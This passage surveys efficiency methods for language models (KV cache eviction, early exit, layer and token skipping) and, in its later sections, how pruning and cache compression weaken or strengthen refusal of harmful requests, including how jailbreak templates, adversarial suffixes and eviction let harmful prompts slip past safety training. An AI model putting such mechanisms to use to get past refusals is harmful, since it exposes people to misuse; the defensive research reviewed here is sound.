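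TriAttention, the most accurate of the scored policies tested, achieved 1.2 and 2.0 times on the same models. Its scoring takes little time for a single request, but in vLLM the whole batch waits whenever the software compresses one request's cache. *EpiKV* (2026) likewise found that computing its scores inside vLLM reduced decoding throughput by 7 to 14%. On a server with plenty of free memory, eviction can therefore slow decoding.

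When memory is scarce, a job may be unable to run without eviction. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-14B with a full cache ran out of memory on an 80 GB chip when it generated 32,000 tokens for each of 16 requests. The same workload fit in memory with eviction.

Adding eviction to serving software takes extra work. vLLM stores the cache in blocks of several tokens, so scattered deletions leave gaps that other requests can't use. To free this space, the *EpiKV* software moves the remaining entries together every 128 steps and releases the empty blocks. Attention-based policies also need attention scores, but a source-code search done for *EpiKV* found no decoding path in vLLM that exposes them.

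The eviction methods available for vLLM in these studies are add-ons written by researchers. Of the four scored policies Wang and colleagues compared, only TriAttention and R-KV had versions for vLLM. All five policies in the *Pitfalls* study are available in KVPress, the library Chen and colleagues used for their experiments. A survey, *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), notes that results often depend on the workload and that few studies test how robust eviction is under complex serving conditions.

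## Varying depth by token, and removing layers and tokens together

Some methods keep every layer of the model and decide during inference how many layers each token passes through. Most use early exit, which stops processing a token through further layers once a test estimates that its prediction has settled.

### When a token can stop

*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compares three common tests, each of which reads a prediction from an intermediate layer, as the logit lens does.

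- Confidence: stop if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.
- Entropy: stop if the entropy of the probabilities falls below a threshold.
- Patience: stop if the top token has stayed the same for several layers in a row.

These tests take a lot of compute because they need the output matrix, which in Llama 3 8B is about 2.4 times as large as a layer. Testing after layers 8, 16 and 24 would take about as much compute as running 7 layers. A test that needs less compute stops a token when the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is high. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) found that this test takes less than 0.1% of the time per token. However, a small change at one layer doesn't guarantee that the changes at later layers will also be small.

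To see how much a perfect test could save, Shan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and recorded the first layer whose top token matched the final one. The average was layer 23.5 on translation and 20.6 on GSM8K, so a perfect test would skip 27% and 36% of the layers. This standard is generous because an early match can be a coincidence, and the top token may change again before it settles. The three real tests stopped far from the ideal layers and made Llama only slightly faster.

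Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found much less room for early exit. Their test also uses the final output, but it compares scores across the whole vocabulary and exits only if their similarity passes a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most 5 points.

| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
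|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B, 0.18% means skipping one layer about every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models leave less room for early exit, although GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, is an exception. They call their figures upper bounds, but Shan and colleagues' perfect test skipped 36% of the layers on GSM8K in a closely related model. That test only had to match the top token, which is much less strict than matching the whole vocabulary's scores. Wei and colleagues' figures are more useful for comparing models than for setting a limit, and even the comparison rests on 100 prompts per test.

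### Missing keys and values

A token that stops after layer 8 has no keys or values in layers 9 to 32. If the next token continues to layer 32, its attention in those layers can't reach the earlier one. Shen and Zou describe four remedies for this missing-cache problem:

- Recomputing: save the representation at the exit and run the skipped layers when a later token needs them. This gives back most of the saving.
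- Ever-earlier exits: let each token stop no later than the one before it. Every entry a token needs then exists, but a hard token late in an answer can't use more layers.
- Copying: treat the representation as if it had stopped changing, and compute the missing entries from it.
- Masking: let later tokens ignore the missing entries. Accuracy suffers, so tokens have to exit later to make up for it.

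With copying, the entries for a skipped layer l are

k(l) = W_K(l) · Norm(h(exit))

v(l) = W_V(l) · Norm(h(exit))

where W_K and W_V are that layer's own key and value matrices. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) uses this method in a robot-control model. Each skipped layer then computes only the normalization, the two products and the position encoding of the key. In Llama 3 8B, the two matrices hold about 4% of a layer's weights, so copying is cheap.

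The copied entries are approximations, and their errors can build up. Shan and colleagues found that copying worked for short translations, but in long ones Llama 2 7B repeated itself and failed to stop. Many tokens in the failed translations exited before layer 10, in the first half of the stack, which later tokens still depend on. The result is therefore compatible with that of Csordás and colleagues, who found that skipping late layers for earlier tokens hardly affects later ones.

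When a token exits early, Shen and Zou's method runs it through 4-bit copies of the remaining layers. The copies produce keys and values close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97. The method made four models 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast on math and code. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with two quantization methods, HQQ and AWQ.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per second |
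|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 25.3 |
| Early exit to 4-bit layers, HQQ | 74.4% | 45.0 |
| All layers in 4 bits, HQQ | 69.8% | 47.5 |
| Early exit to 4-bit layers, AWQ | 77.3% | 46.9 |
| All layers in 4 bits, AWQ | 76.2% | 48.1 |

With HQQ, tokens went through only about 3 of the 32 original layers on average, then through quantized versions of the rest. The speedup therefore comes from quantization, not reduced depth. Early exit preserves some accuracy, but with AWQ it scores only 1.1 points higher than quantizing everything.

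### How much depth TIDE could skip

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *TIDE*, avoid the missing-cache problem by running every layer and choosing an exit afterwards:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and record each token's representation at every fourth layer.
2. Call a token converged at a layer if its cosine similarity to the final representation exceeds 0.98.
3. At each of these checkpoints, train a small network, called a router, to recognize converged tokens.
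4. During inference, run all the layers, then predict from the earliest checkpoint whose router gives a high enough score.

Their illustration uses three tokens in a 32-layer model. "The" exits after 8 layers, "cat" exits after 16, and "sat" goes through all 32. That makes 56 layer operations instead of 96, a 42% reduction.

In calibration, however, all 339,853 tokens in DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B converged only at layer 31, which Jaber and Jaber call the penultimate checkpoint. In Qwen3 8B, all 314,530 converged at layer 35 of 36. Layer numbers start at 0, and a router at layer k reads that layer's output, so layer 31 seems to be the DeepSeek model's final layer. If so, step 2 compares the final representation with itself, and convergence at that layer is not evidence of redundancy.

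In a test of TIDE on 16 prompts, 16 of 322 tokens exited at layer 11 and the rest at layer 31. Even if TIDE had skipped every layer after the exit, it would have saved only about 3% of the layer operations. The 16 early exits could have been the first token of each prompt, which often acts as an attention sink, but Jaber and Jaber don't identify them.

TIDE reduced prefill time by 5.5 to 7.2% on the DeepSeek model. All the layers ran, so this gain can't come from skipping layers, and Jaber and Jaber attribute it to faster handling of the output. With eight requests in a batch, throughput fell by 16%.

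The last few layers change the representation considerably, so similarity to the final vector stays low until near the end, even when the top token is already right. The gap between 42% and 3% therefore doesn't prove that every token needs every layer. A lower threshold would allow earlier exits, but Jaber and Jaber didn't measure how much this would reduce accuracy, and they tested written answers on only one math problem. The safe saving depends on how much change in the output is acceptable, and at a similarity threshold of 0.98 it is close to zero in these models.

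Batching reduces the saving further. TIDE and River-LLM let a batch exit only if every request in it passes the test. If each of eight requests independently passes 90% of the time, all eight pass only 43% of the time.

### Training for early exit and verifying the result

*FlexEE* (2026) attributes the poor quality of early exits to training, since an ordinary model learns to predict only from its last layer. Developers can instead add up the prediction losses from several layers:

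total loss = loss(1) + loss(2) + … + loss(L)

Shan and colleagues found that this training made exit tests more accurate in BERT and its relative RoBERTa, but often weakened the full model. BERT's accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 70% to 62%. Llama 2 also performed worse with copied keys and values after this training.

LayerSkip, which Elhoushi and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines early-exit losses with random layer dropping during training. It treats the early predictions as a draft and then checks them, an approach called self-speculative decoding:

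1. Generate several draft tokens with only the first E layers.
2. Run the remaining layers on the whole draft at once to see which token the full model would choose at each position.
3. Keep the draft up to the first disagreement, use the full model's token there, and start again.

Suppose a 32-layer model drafts five tokens with its first 8 layers. Drafting reads 5 × 8 = 40 layers from memory, and checking reads the other 24 once, for a total of 64 reads. Generating five tokens normally takes 160. If only the first two draft tokens are right, the model produces three tokens with 64 reads instead of 96. If the first draft token is wrong, it produces one token with 64 reads instead of 32.

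If the model always picks its most likely token, LayerSkip produces the same text as decoding without drafting. Checking the drafted tokens also fills the cache in the upper layers, so no entries are missing. Every token in the final text still passes through all the layers, and rejected tokens add extra work, so LayerSkip saves memory reads rather than arithmetic. This helps most when few requests run together.

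### Letting tokens skip a layer and return

In Mixture-of-Depths, which Raposo and colleagues introduced in 2024, a token can skip one layer and rejoin at the next. A router scores the tokens, and only the top k go through the layer. With f for what the layer adds and r for a token's score,

h(l+1) = h(l) + r · f(h(l)) for the selected tokens

h(l+1) = h(l) for the others

Multiplying by r lets training adjust the router. If k is a quarter of the tokens, the layer does a quarter of the linear work and compares a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens. Skipped tokens have no cache entries at that layer, but the model learns during training to do without those entries. During generation, the router can't rank a token against the whole sequence because later tokens don't exist yet, so it needs a rule that can be applied to each token separately.

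*Pruning All-Rounder* (Suo, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists results for γ-MoD, which adapts this idea to image-and-text models. With about 72% of the original computation, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score barely changed on POPE, which tests whether a model imagines objects, going from 86.1 to 86.0. Its score on MMBench, a broader test, fell from 65.3 to 59.3.

### Why separate rankings don't combine

Removing the lowest-ranked layers and tokens together could save more, but each ranking depends on the rest of the model and its input staying the same. Suo and colleagues measured the similarity between the input and output of layers 17 to 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With all the tokens present, layers 17 and 20 looked the most redundant. After they dropped half of the tokens based on attention, the similarities changed sharply, and different choices of tokens produced different layer rankings.

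Part of the reason is that a layer's score is an average over tokens. Take two layers and a prompt of 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, with these invented cosine similarities:

| Layer | Image tokens | Text tokens | Average, all tokens | Average, half of the image tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.971 | 0.972 |

Layer A looks more redundant before the tokens are removed, and layer B looks more redundant afterward, although both layers process the remaining tokens as before. In a real model, the remaining tokens' representations also change because they have fewer tokens to attend to. Deleting a layer can also affect which tokens are dispensable, because it can delay or prevent the transfer of a token's information to other tokens.

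Suo and colleagues then compared rule-based selection with learned selection. Their learned selector is a small transformer block that takes the image and the question as input and ranks image tokens and layers. They trained it on 5,000 unlabeled examples to select removals that keep the output close to the full model's.

| Removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1 | 66.7 |
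| 4 layers, by similarity | 81.4 | 61.6 |
| 400 image tokens, by attention | 72.8 | 59.8 |
| Both, by these rules | 64.4 | 54.5 |
| 4 layers, learned | 85.8 | 65.1 |
| 400 image tokens, learned | 76.5 | 63.0 |
| Both, learned together | 76.1 | 62.7 |

Most of the loss from the combined rules is the sum of the losses from removing tokens and layers separately, although Suo and colleagues blame the low scores on the mutual influence of tokens and layers. On POPE, the separate losses add up to 18.0 points and the combined loss was 21.7. On SEED-Bench, they add up to 12.0 and the combined loss was 12.2. Learned selection clearly helped, but Suo and colleagues didn't combine a layer selector and a token selector trained separately, so the gain may come from selecting each kind better and not from choosing them jointly.

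The more recent *Probe and Skip*, by Wu and colleagues, lets tokens skip the attention or feed-forward sublayers in layers 10 to 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, and also drops tokens entirely in stages. For attention, it keeps the tokens that receive the highest scores from the prompt's last token in the same layer. For the feed-forward sublayer, it multiplies this score by an estimate of how much the sublayer would change the token, computed with a much smaller approximation of the sublayer. The method requires no training.

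On LongBench, the average score fell only from 47.98 to 47.80, while the first output token arrived 1.68 times as fast. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, skipping attention alone gave a speedup of 1.44 times, skipping feed-forward sublayers as well raised it to 2.15, and dropping tokens in stages raised it to 2.46. Without the staged dropping, the LongBench score was 46.11. Wu and colleagues explain that irrelevant tokens spread attention more thinly and make the important ones harder to identify, so removing some tokens improved the choice of which others could skip a sublayer.

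The cache stores only the tokens that take part in attention at each layer, which made it 59% smaller at 32,000 tokens. But the method chooses these tokens based on the last token of the prompt, and a later part of the answer may need others. The method also doesn't remove any layer entirely, so the model's weights take up as much memory as before.

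## How removing layers or weights changes refusal

Layer pruning tends to make chat models refuse fewer harmful requests. Dhoka and colleagues tested four small models, which refused 66 to 97% of the unsafe prompts from XSTest before pruning and 29 to 51% after losing between an eighth and a quarter of their layers. Deleting individual weights has less consistent effects, and in some experiments it increased refusals.

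Part of the drop in refusals after layer pruning may come from general damage to the model, since phrase matching counts gibberish as compliance. Dhoka and colleagues didn't judge whether the compliant answers were harmful, so their results show that the pruned models declined less often, but not that they gave more usable help with harmful requests.

### Two refusal rates behind one score

With u and b for the refusal rates on unsafe and benign prompts, the balanced score that Dhoka and colleagues use comes to

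balanced score = 0.5 + (u − b) / 2

The balanced score depends only on the gap between the two refusal rates, so it stays the same if both fall by the same amount. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they fell by nearly the same amount. The intact model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones, a gap of 46 points and a score of 0.73. After pruning and healing on a mix without safety data, it refused 50% and 6%, a gap of 44 points and a score of 0.72. Its retention was 0.99, even though it complied with half of the unsafe prompts, up from 3%. Some users might prefer the healed model because it refuses far fewer benign prompts, but the balanced score doesn't reflect this tradeoff.

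The gap is still informative because it measures how differently a model treats the two kinds of prompts. The table gives the gap in percentage points, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Gap before pruning | Gap after pruning, before healing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 48 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 70 | 45 |

Pruning therefore made the models generally compliant and also made their refusals less selective. In Qwen, healing without safety data restored most of the gap (from 17 to 44 points) but left the model far more likely to comply with unsafe requests than before pruning.

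### Pruning weights and resisting jailbreaks

An older experiment gave a more encouraging result. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, deleted 10, 20 or 30% of the attention weights in three 7-billion-parameter models, without healing. They used Wanda, a method that gives each weight the score

S(i, j) = |W(i, j)| · ‖X(j)‖

where X(j) holds the values of input feature j over all calibration tokens. In each row of a weight matrix, Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero.

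Hasan and colleagues combined 225 harmful tasks with 10 jailbreak templates, which use methods such as role-play to get around safety training. Llama 2 Chat refused more of the 2,250 prompts as pruning increased to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30%, it refused fewer than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately and Mistral Instruct v0.2 hardly at all. Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the three trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps mainly when a model already has strong safety training.

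They suggest that after pruning, the template draws less of the model's attention away from the harmful task. To test this, they measured how much of the attention from the task's tokens went to other tokens of the same task. This share peaked at 20% pruning, as refusal did. The pruned model also assigned lower probability to the templates than the intact model did, although both assigned equal probability to the bare tasks. These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, since pruning changes many things at once.

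Their other tests provide little further support. When they put requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, into the same templates, refusals rose only from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720. They also tried an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded four times against the intact model, never at 30% pruning, and four times at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives 0.09.

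The jailbreak experiment included no benign prompts. As the Qwen example shows, a model can refuse more unsafe requests simply because it refuses more of everything, so the gain for Llama 2 could have come with more over-refusal.

### Whether the results conflict

Hasan and colleagues removed much less than Dhoka and colleagues did. Attention holds about a third of the weights in a layer of Llama 2 7B, so deleting 20% of the attention weights removes about 7% of the layer's weights, and every layer still runs.

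Two later studies pruned weights more heavily. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (Li, Wang and Duan, 2026) reused the 2,250 jailbreak prompts. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used AdvBench requests with adversarial suffixes, text that attackers optimize to prevent a refusal. The table shows their results with Wanda next to those of the other two studies.

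| Study | Removed | Unsafe prompts | What counts as safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhoka and colleagues | 12.5–25% of layers | Plain requests | A refusal phrase | Falls in all four models |
| Hasan and colleagues | 10–30% of attention weights | Jailbreak templates | An outright refusal | Llama 2 rises up to 20%, then falls |
| Li and colleagues | 20% or 50% of weights | The same templates | Any answer a classifier calls safe | At 50%, Llama 2 rises from 69.6% to 75.2%, Vicuna 1.5 falls from 5.4% to 1.7% |
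| Chhabra and Khalili | 50% of weights | Requests with suffixes | A refusal phrase | Llama 2 falls from 91% to 76%, Llama 3 from 99% to 87% |

The layer-pruning result and the gain from lightly pruning weights are compatible because they come from different models, prompts and amounts of damage. Nobody has tested both kinds of pruning on one model with the same prompts and judge.

The results for heavily pruned Llama 2 are harder to reconcile. Hasan and colleagues found that its safety declined at 30% pruning, while Li and colleagues found that it improved at 50%. Different scoring methods probably explain much of this. Hasan and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to sort answers into refusals, failed attempts to comply and successful attempts, and they counted failed attempts as successful jailbreaks. Li and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which only labels answers safe or unsafe. If a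 model damaged by pruning tries to comply with a harmful request but writes nonsense, the first method counts the answer as a jailbreak, while Llama Guard may label it safe.

Li and colleagues observed something similar in an image-and-text model, LLaVA-1.6 7B. They deleted half of its weights, choosing them with a general prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." The model then gave safe answers to all the harmful requests in FigStep, a test that hides requests in images. But its accuracy on TextVQA was 47.5%, compared with 64.2% when they deleted 20% the same way. They attribute the safety gain largely to lost capacity. The pruned model may fail to fulfill some requests because it can't read them in the images.

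Light pruning can raise refusal in a model with strong safety training, but the evidence comes mainly from one 2023 model. Removing whole layers lowered refusal in all four newer models, and removing half the weights made Llama 2 and Llama 3 easier to attack. It is safer to assume that pruning will weaken refusal unless tests show otherwise.

### Why refusal may depend on few components

One explanation for these losses is that refusal relies on a small part of the network that matters little for ordinary text, so a pruning rule calibrated on such text can remove it.

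Suppose an input feature has a typical value of 0.1 on ordinary text and 5 on harmful requests. If the calibration data contain no harmful requests, Wanda scores the feature's weights by multiplying their magnitudes by a factor proportional to 0.1, and will probably delete many of them. If a tenth of the calibration tokens come from harmful requests, the factor is instead proportional to √(0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 5²), or about 1.6, so the same weights score about 16 times as high.

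Chhabra and Khalili compared the two kinds of calibration data. Wanda raised the success rate of suffix attacks on Llama 2 from 9% to 24% when calibrated on general instructions, but only to 13% when calibrated on harmful requests and the model's refusals. In Llama 3, the rate rose from 1% to 13% with general instructions and to 4% with refusals. Each figure is based on 100 requests, but the increase was smaller with refusals in both models.

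Recent work also supports the idea that safety behavior has its own small set of weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for benign tasks. Deleting these weights, 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model), made harmful answers much rarer, even under jailbreaks. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. Most other abilities survived, but the models followed instructions less well and refused more benign requests. The separation was clearer in models with safety training than in their base versions.

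These weights support harmful answers rather than refusals, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how models refuse. But deleting them made the models more cautious, so some of them evidently suppress refusal. This suggests why pruning can make a model refuse more or less often. If a general pruning rule removes more of the weights that suppress refusal than of those that support it, the model will refuse more often.

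Si, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* how much the choice of weights matters. They deleted about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the same model that hardly benefited from Wanda, choosing those more active during unsafe answers than during safe ones. The share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. In a 23-billion-parameter Mistral model, unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8% and over-refusal rose from 16.3% to 24.3%.

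If safety is fragile because it depends on few components, training that involves more of them should make it sturdier. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. During fine-tuning, they gradually switched off the parts most involved in refusal, so that the rest of the network had to learn to refuse, and then switched them back on. Attacks aimed at such parts became much less effective. For Llama 3 8B, the average harmfulness of answers under one such attack fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over-refusal changed little, rising from 2% to 4% in one model, staying at 4% in another and falling to 1% in the other two. This is good evidence that models can refuse in a more distributed way. The training might also protect refusal from ordinary pruning, but they tested it only against deliberate attacks.

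Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction, the average difference between a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts. Chhabra and Khalili found that such a direction still controls refusal after compression. Quantization barely changed it (its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99), but pruning half of the weights lowered the similarity to between 0.34 and 0.90. They blame this turn in the direction for the loss of safety. But in both Llama models, calibrating on refusals turned the direction further than calibrating on general instructions did, and preserved refusal better. How far the direction turns is therefore a poor predictor of how much refusal a model loses.

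Calibrating on general text also can't fully explain the losses after layer pruning. Dhoka and colleagues calibrated on 126 texts, including 21 from a safety set with both harmful and benign requests. But their rule, Block Influence, averages over all texts, so a few harmful requests may have had little weight. Suppose one text in twelve is a harmful request, and a layer scores 0.20 on those texts and 0.02 on the rest. Its average is 0.035, so the rule would delete it before a layer that scores 0.04 on every text.

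### Protecting refusal during pruning

A pruning rule can protect the parts that respond to harmful prompts. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added this protection to Probe Pruning, which chooses what to skip separately for each batch of prompts. Their version, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), works as follows:

1. Run a small sample of the batch's tokens through a few layers and record how active each channel (input feature of a weight matrix) is.
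2. Compare this pattern with stored patterns for harmful and benign prompts.
3. If it is closer to the harmful pattern, reserve places for the channels that are most active on harmful prompts.
4. Fill the remaining places with the channels that score highest on the usual criterion, and skip the rest.

With 1,000 channels and 30% pruning, AAPP keeps 700 channels and reserves 300 of those when it detects a harmful prompt. On jailbreak prompts, Llama 2 7B refused 57% of the time with AAPP, 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% with randomly chosen channels. Across three models, AAPP's refusal rate was 13 to 50% higher than Probe Pruning's.

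Patel and colleagues measure accuracy against the unpruned model's decisions, and Llama 2's rose from 62% to 74%. Indiscriminate refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but they don't report over-refusal separately, so the effect on benign users is unknown. The protection also depends on recognizing a harmful prompt from a small sample of tokens. If the detector misses a harmful prompt, pruning proceeds as usual.

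Repairing a model after pruning has had smaller effects. Chhabra and Khalili slightly strengthened the original refusal direction in one layer. In Llama 2 pruned using general instructions as calibration data, this lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 24% to about 14%, compared with 9% before pruning. In Llama 3, the rate fell only from 13% to about 11%, compared with 1% before pruning. Accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 2 points, but none of those tests measured over-refusal.

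A simpler method is to add safety data to the healing mix. Dhoka and colleagues measured how this affects both refusal rates. Their safety data combined harmful requests with benign instructions, and the intact model wrote the answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The unsafe rates marked "about" are calculated from the reported balanced scores and benign rates.

| Version | Unsafe prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Balanced score |
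|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Healed without safety data, 1M tokens | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Healed on equal shares of six datasets, 1M tokens | About 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Healed on equal shares of six datasets, 4.48M tokens | About 98% | 52% | 0.73 |
| Healed in proportion to damage, 1M tokens | About 68% | 9% | 0.80 |

When safety data made up one-sixth of the healing data, the pruned model again refused almost every unsafe prompt, but it also refused too many benign ones, as the intact model did. Healing for longer hardly changed this, since every additional safety example came from the same overcautious intact model. SmolLM2 showed a similar tradeoff. After healing on a data mix with equal shares, it refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of benign ones. With a mix that a planning algorithm chose, it refused 43% and 8%.

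The last row of the table comes from a training mix that gave each ability tokens in proportion to how much pruning had damaged it. The balanced score had fallen by only a fifth, so safety received a small share, roughly 5% if the damage on the planning questions resembled that on the test. Qwen then refused fewer unsafe prompts than the intact model but far fewer benign ones, and its balanced score was the highest in the table. This version may be the best one for an assistant that mostly answers harmless questions, but it complies with about a third of unsafe requests, which is probably too many for an assistant that strangers will try to misuse. A better remedy in that case would be to heal on more safety data from a teacher that refuses less indiscriminately.

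## How removing tokens changes refusal

Removing prompt tokens before the later layers can also make a model refuse less often, even when its weights are intact. In experiments, dropping tokens from a harmful request has made models less likely to refuse in some cases and less able to help in others. The first effect can occur when the model loses the words that show the request is harmful, and the second when it loses the details of what the user wants.

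Most of these experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with. Some count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and others use a second model to judge whether the answer is unsafe.

### Eviction under attack

*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with FastKV, which combines eviction with token pruning. All tokens pass through the layers up to a chosen one, after which only the most recent tokens and those with the highest attention scores continue. The harmful prompts came from AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write jailbreaks. When FastKV kept 25% of the tokens, the attack success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% with an AdvPrompter based on the Llama model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% with one based on Mistral NeMo. These are averages over ten random seeds, and in the Mistral case the results with and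 without FastKV barely overlapped.

Ni and Lao suggest that a jailbreak's wording draws attention away from the harmful request inside it, so FastKV drops the request's tokens and the later layers have too little information to trigger a refusal. This is plausible, but they don't report which tokens FastKV dropped. They also count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the increase in successful attacks may be refusals that were worded differently. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed such refusals under a different eviction policy in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*.

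Gupta (2025) called the loss of safety under eviction a "safety tax" and reduced it by pinning the safety policy's tokens in the cache. This resembles the whitelist that reduced leakage of system prompts.

Whether compression helps or hurts also depends on the attack. In *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, Ma, Gao and colleagues tested four model families and found that cache compression made some jailbreaks fail and others succeed more often. Attacks produced by automated optimization or hidden in an encoding tended to fail. The researchers explain that these attacks pull attention away from the harmful request, so the compressor evicts the request. Handwritten jailbreaks succeeded more often when the compressor merged cache entries aggressively in the early layers. A merging method that adapts to each attention head reduced attack success to 0%.

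Both studies thus assume that eviction removes the harmful request, but one links this to weaker refusal and the other to failed attacks. *RobustKV* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses eviction as a defense, removing the critical tokens of harmful requests from the cache. The outcome may depend on how much of the request is left. The model can't comply if the whole request is gone, but if only the most telling words are missing, it may answer the rest without recognizing it as harmful. FastKV may preserve more of the request than the number of remaining tokens suggests, because the early layers process every token and can pass the content of removed tokens on to those that remain.

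### A refusal direction among the keys

Ni and Lao looked for a counterpart of the residual stream's refusal direction among the keys, which eviction policies already use to score tokens. For each head in a layer, they computed

v = average key in harmful prompts − average key in harmless prompts

A token's harm score h(t) is the length of its key along v, averaged over heads. Among 104 harmful and 104 harmless prompts, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher average token score at layer 15 than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. The score separated harmful from harmless prompts less well in the early layers, with a figure of 81.5% at layer 4 in the validation data.

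DeepSeek-V3 wrote the harmless prompts by rephrasing the harmful ones to reverse their intent while keeping most of the wording. This is a stricter test than using unrelated harmless prompts, but the direction may partly reflect DeepSeek's writing style. Ni and Lao acknowledge that they didn't test the direction on prompts from other sources.

Their method, AnchorKV, lowers the attention score a(t) of tokens that look harmful, so that FastKV drops them sooner:

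score(t) = a(t) − λ · ā · max(h(t) − θ, 0)

Here ā is the average attention score, θ is a threshold halfway between the typical scores of harmful and harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens are exempt because they are often attention sinks. The table shows the effect on jailbreaks and on LongBench, where the model scored 49.23 with the full cache.

| Penalty λ | Attack success rate | LongBench average |
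|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 68% | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 47.55 |
| 1 | 15% | 47.48 |
| 10 | 13% | 46.57 |
| 100 | 55% | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78% | 43.68 |

A moderate penalty lowered LongBench scores only slightly and reduced attack success to less than half its average with the full cache. The model may therefore have become more cautious than before compression. LongBench contains ordinary long-document tasks, so it doesn't test whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

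With a penalty of 300, attacks succeeded more often than with plain FastKV. Ni and Lao's explanation is that the remaining tokens no longer represent the prompt, so the model falls back on formulaic safety text. But formulaic refusals would contain the refusal phrases they search for and so lower the attack success rate. It seems more likely that the model could no longer identify the request and wrote something unrelated, which phrase matching counts as a successful attack.

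The success of moderate penalties is also hard to reconcile with their account of why FastKV weakens refusal. If the model complies because it has lost the harmful tokens, dropping more of them should weaken refusal further. Perhaps the model has already recognized the request as harmful by layer 15, and the most recent tokens, which are always kept, carry this information to later layers. Dropping the harmful tokens at layer 15 would then remove details the model needs to comply, while keeping the information that the request is harmful.

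The settings behind these results are also uncertain. By default, AnchorKV exempts the 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores from the penalty. If FastKV keeps only 25% of tokens, the exempt tokens fill the whole budget and the penalty can't change the selection. The experiment must have used a larger budget or a smaller exemption, but Ni and Lao don't specify which. The experiment also used only one random seed.

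### Prompts condensed into vectors

Another way to shorten the input is to have a separate encoder condense the text into vectors, which the language model reads in place of the tokens. Such systems usually condense a long document and leave the user's question as tokens. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, condensed the entire request as a stress test. They used the In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE), which produces a fixed number of vectors, and the ARC-Encoder, which produces a variable number. The table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts before and after compression, as judged by Gemma 3 27B.

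| Model and encoder | Own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ICAE | 97.4%, 85.9% | 99.0%, 77.0% | 99.6%, 91.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8%, 10.9% | 57.5%, 16.5% | 62.7%, 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2%, 36.5% | 84.0%, 47.5% | 93.5%, 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5%, 9.0% | 28.5%, 23.5% | 42.9%, 31.5% |

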